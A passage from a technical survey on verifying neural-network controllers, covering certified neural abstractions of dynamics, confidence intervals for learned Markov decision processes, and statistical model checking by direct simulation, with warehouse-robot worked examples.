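2. ask a solver for any state x where |f(x) − N(x)| exceeds ε
3. if there is one, add it and some nearby states to the samples, return to step 1
4. otherwise ε is a proven bound on the error
```

The finished model moves according to N(x) + d, where the adversary can choose any disturbance d of size up to ε at every moment. One possible choice is d = f(x) − N(x), which reproduces the real motion exactly. Every real trajectory is therefore also a trajectory of the model, so the system is safe if the model is safe.

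Unlike CEGAR on a learned model, this loop can find behaviour missing from the model, because it treats any state where the model is wrong as a counterexample, whether or not the error makes the model look unsafe.

The model also has a finite part, because each combination of active and inactive ReLU neurons defines a region in which N is linear. A standard tool can therefore analyse the model as a set of modes, each with simple motion. With 26 neurons there could be 67 million combinations, but a model of a jet engine needed only eight modes. Abate and colleagues proved all six of their test systems safe over short time spans, taking between 19 seconds and about five minutes for each. Flow*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, proved only two of the six safe, but it was much faster on those two, taking 1.3 seconds for the jet engine compared with 215. *On the Trade-off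 Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) adds versions with constant motion in each region, which are easier to analyse, and versions with nonlinear motion, which are more precise.

The test systems had at most three variables, and the solver query in step 2 took the most time. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) replaces this query. The method divides the state space into boxes and approximates f in each box by a linear function with a proven error bound, so that a solver for neural networks can do the comparison. It splits any box that is too large for a tight bound. For a water tank and a network with three layers of 64 neurons, this reduced the time from 459 seconds to 0.56 seconds. The method also certified a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, whereas the older solver had no result after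 an hour.

A network can have a low average error and still exceed the error tolerance in some states. In one experiment, a network that predicts 50 steps of a system's motion had a mean squared error of 0.002 on test data, but the certifier found 29 counterexamples with an error above the tolerance of 0.1. The certifier also proved that the network stays within the tolerance on 99.03% of the state space, so engineers could restrict the system to that part.

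For an extracted policy, one would have to compare two networks. Mathiesen and colleagues did this with a network of 4.2 million parameters and a compressed copy with 67,000. Certifying that their outputs differ by at most 0.6 took 89 hours and required 3.5 million boxes. These networks predict the motion of a system with three variables, whereas a policy that uses a camera has thousands of inputs.

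A bound on the difference between the small and large networks' action scores would be enough to make a learned policy model sound, even if the networks don't always agree. Suppose every action's score in the small network is within ε of its score in the large one. Then whichever action the large network picks, its score in the small network is at most 2ε below the best. The finite model can therefore keep every action within 2ε of the best score and let the adversary choose among them. The model then includes every action the large network could pick, but if ε is large, it may keep so many actions that every check fails.

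A certified error can also grow over time. If the motion multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most L per step, the total error after k steps is at most

ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

If each step adds an error of 1 centimetre, the bound on the total error after 100 steps is 1 metre for L = 1 and more than a kilometre for L = 1.1. For L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 10 centimetres, because each step shrinks the existing error by at least 10% before adding the new one. Certified models therefore work best for systems that a controller keeps stable.

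All of this requires comparing the model with either a formula for the real dynamics or guaranteed bounds on them. If engineers can only observe the robot, they need statistics instead.

### Intervals around sampled probabilities

Instead of taking each observed frequency as the true probability, a modeller can put an interval around it and check the resulting interval MDP. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) gives the standard formula, which follows from Hoeffding's inequality. After N visits to a state, the true probability of a transition lies within

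w = √( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

of the observed frequency, except with probability γ. To make a statement about the whole model, one divides the permitted error among all the transitions.

Suppose the modeller can tell the aisles apart and records 1,000 crossings. The robot enters the cluttered aisle 100 times and crashes there 50 times. There are two unknown probabilities, so for 95% confidence overall, each gets an error rate of 2.5%:

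```
probability of entering the cluttered aisle   0.1 ± 0.047    (N = 1,000)
probability of a crash there                  0.5 ± 0.148    (N = 100)
crash probability from the start, at most     0.147 · 0.648 = 0.095
crash probability from the start, at least    0.053 · 0.352 = 0.019
```

The robot meets the bound of 0.1 with 95% confidence. The modeller can also reuse the intervals, without new data, when conditions change in a known way. For example, if the robot will enter the cluttered aisle with probability 0.6, its crash probability is at most 0.6 · 0.648 ≈ 0.39.

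Dividing the permitted error among 10,000 transitions, instead of assigning it all to one, makes the intervals less than twice as wide. Collecting enough data is harder, because N counts only the visits to one particular state. If the robot reaches a state once in 1,000 runs, it needs about 100,000 runs to visit that state 100 times.

Better statistical methods need fewer samples. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is designed for yes-or-no counts and is much narrower than Hoeffding's for probabilities near 0 or 1. Together with knowledge of the model's structure, such improvements reduced the number of samples by up to a factor of 100.

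Many methods have misused these intervals. They collect data, compute the intervals, and collect more data if the result is too imprecise. But each interval is valid only for a number of samples chosen in advance, and these methods decide when to stop based on the results. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work, where it invalidates the correctness proofs. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) avoids it by giving each round a smaller share of the permitted error, but its original code did not divide the error properly. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once. Their method needed 50 times fewer samples on average than a corrected version of the 2019 method.

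None of this corrects an abstraction that merges states it should keep separate. If the log records only "aisle", more data narrows the interval for the crash probability towards 0.05, which is wrong by a factor of ten for the cluttered aisle. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a model with uncertain probabilities to block unsafe actions, but its soundness proof assumes that the map from real states to abstract ones is a valid abstraction.

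Engineers who know part of the physics can combine both kinds of caution. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) deals with continuous systems with random noise and uncertain physical parameters, such as a drone's mass. Because the parameters are uncertain, each noise sample leads to a set of possible next states. For each region of the abstraction, the method counts how many of these sets lie entirely inside it and how many at least touch it. The first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability, and the second gives an upper bound. The tool *DARSY* (2026) builds interval MDPs from a fixed dataset for systems with unknown dynamics.

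### Does learning a model pay?

A model fitted to simulated runs contains no information that the runs lack, so it may be better to use the runs directly. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* on communication protocols and other systems with known Markov chains. They compared three methods, giving each between 30 seconds and 30 minutes. Two learned a chain from sampled runs and checked it with PRISM. One of these was a variant of Alergia, and the other used a genetic algorithm to decide which histories to merge. The third was plain simulation.

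Simulation was significantly more accurate than learning. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with eight states, but its results were very inaccurate for some larger ones. The results also fluctuated as the amount of data grew, so a user couldn't tell when to stop adding data. In a protocol for electing a leader, the true probability of success jumps as the number of rounds increases. Simulation reproduced this jump, but the learned chain smoothed it out.

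In one protocol, the failure was so rare that the samples didn't contain it, and the learned models gave it a probability of 0. Simulation didn't help either, because it draws on the same kind of runs. When a system had dozens of integer variables, learning took days and became feasible only after Wang and colleagues simplified the recorded states by hand.

One proposed use for learning is with systems that nobody can restart thousands of times. An example is a water treatment plant for which only one long recording was available. The learned models predicted three of its sensors with an average accuracy of at least 97% per reading. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the readings change slowly and a model that mostly predicts "no change" will usually be right. A safety engineer cares more about the sudden changes.

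The study is ten years old and doesn't include neural policies or the learned state spaces of Delgrange and colleagues. But the learning algorithm doesn't much affect its main finding, which is that merging histories adds an error that doesn't arise when counting crashes.

### Simulating the network directly

Direct simulation avoids most of the errors described in this section. The network itself picks every action, so there is no extracted controller that could differ from it, and no abstraction merges states. If the failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01 and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so 299 runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 1%.

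If the engineers decide in advance to tolerate one failure, they need about 470 runs. Estimating an arbitrary probability to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and roughly half as many with Clopper-Pearson.

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, warn that many tools for this task use unsound statistics. The textbook interval, for instance, takes its width from the observed variation. If the warehouse robot makes 20 crossings without a crash, there is no variation, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and wrongly implies that a crash is impossible. The correct upper limit on the crash probability at 95% confidence is 14%.

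The simulation also needs an environment. Mazouni and colleagues describe deep statistical model checking, a method by Gros and co-workers, who applied it to a racing game. The network chooses the actions in an executable formal model of the task. The method works with any network, but someone has to write the model, and the result depends on that model as much as a proof would.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) used simulation to test 25 publicly available policies for walking robots. A policy passed if, with 99% confidence, it reached an unsafe state, such as a fall, in at most 1% of random scenarios. Only six passed, and four of these control the same one-legged robot. None of the four policies for a humanoid passed. All 25 came from a library of trained policies that researchers use as a reference, so a high average reward evidently guarantees little about safety.

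Curcio and colleagues also train their own policies, adding the scenarios in which a policy fails the test to its training and then testing the new version. Their humanoid passed and earned one of the highest rewards in the literature. However, each retest gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. If each round allows a 1% chance of error, confidence after five rounds may be as low as 95%. The guarantee also covers only the starting positions and disturbances that the simulator samples, so using a simulator protects no better against changed conditions than using a learned model.

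### When a finite model is worth its cost

A finite model adds little when the goal is to estimate a single failure probability for a fixed network, a tolerance of around 1% is acceptable, and a good simulator is available. According to Budde and colleagues, simulation easily beats exhaustive model checking in tool competitions whenever a statistical guarantee is acceptable. Simulation also needs almost no memory because it never stores the state space.

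Both a finite model and a set of recorded runs can answer many questions without new runs. Bounding the probability of each of 100 kinds of failure by 1%, with 95% confidence in all the bounds together, takes about 760 runs with none of these failures, compared with 300 for a single kind. The model has an advantage only when a new question involves a different starting state or changed probabilities. The interval model of the warehouse could handle both because it represented the aisles separately.

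Finite models have a larger advantage over simulation for properties without a time limit. A simulation has to stop, and a robot that hasn't crashed by then may still crash later. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) shows that cutting off the runs adds a second error to the sampling error. Keeping this second error small requires knowing how long the system takes to settle into its long-term behaviour. A finite model needs no cutoff because its linear equations cover infinitely many steps. If the model is learned, though, its errors also compound over those steps, and a transition missing from the data can change the long-term probability from 0 to 1.

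The strongest reason to build a model is to find the worst-case choices. Suppose people in the warehouse can open or close 20 doors, and nobody knows how they will decide. There are about a million fixed combinations, so simulating each one 300 times would take about 300 million runs. A model checker finds the worst combination in one calculation. Kueffner and colleagues similarly say that sampling whole runs is often faster than computing the answer when only chance is left, but that systems with open choices call for a model, even one with estimated probabilities.

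A model also has an advantage over simulation when failures are very rare, but only if someone derived the model rather than learning it from samples. The platelet study found a failure probability of about 3 in 10 billion for the best possible policy, and confirming this by simulation would take billions of runs.

Simulation also produces counterexamples, and these are always real within the simulator, while a model's may not be. But simulation finds failures only by chance and doesn't show how close the successful runs came to failing. A model checker computes the probability of a crash from every state of the model, and engineers can use these probabilities to decide where to start further simulations of the network. Any crash found this way is real in the simulator, even if the model's probability was inaccurate.
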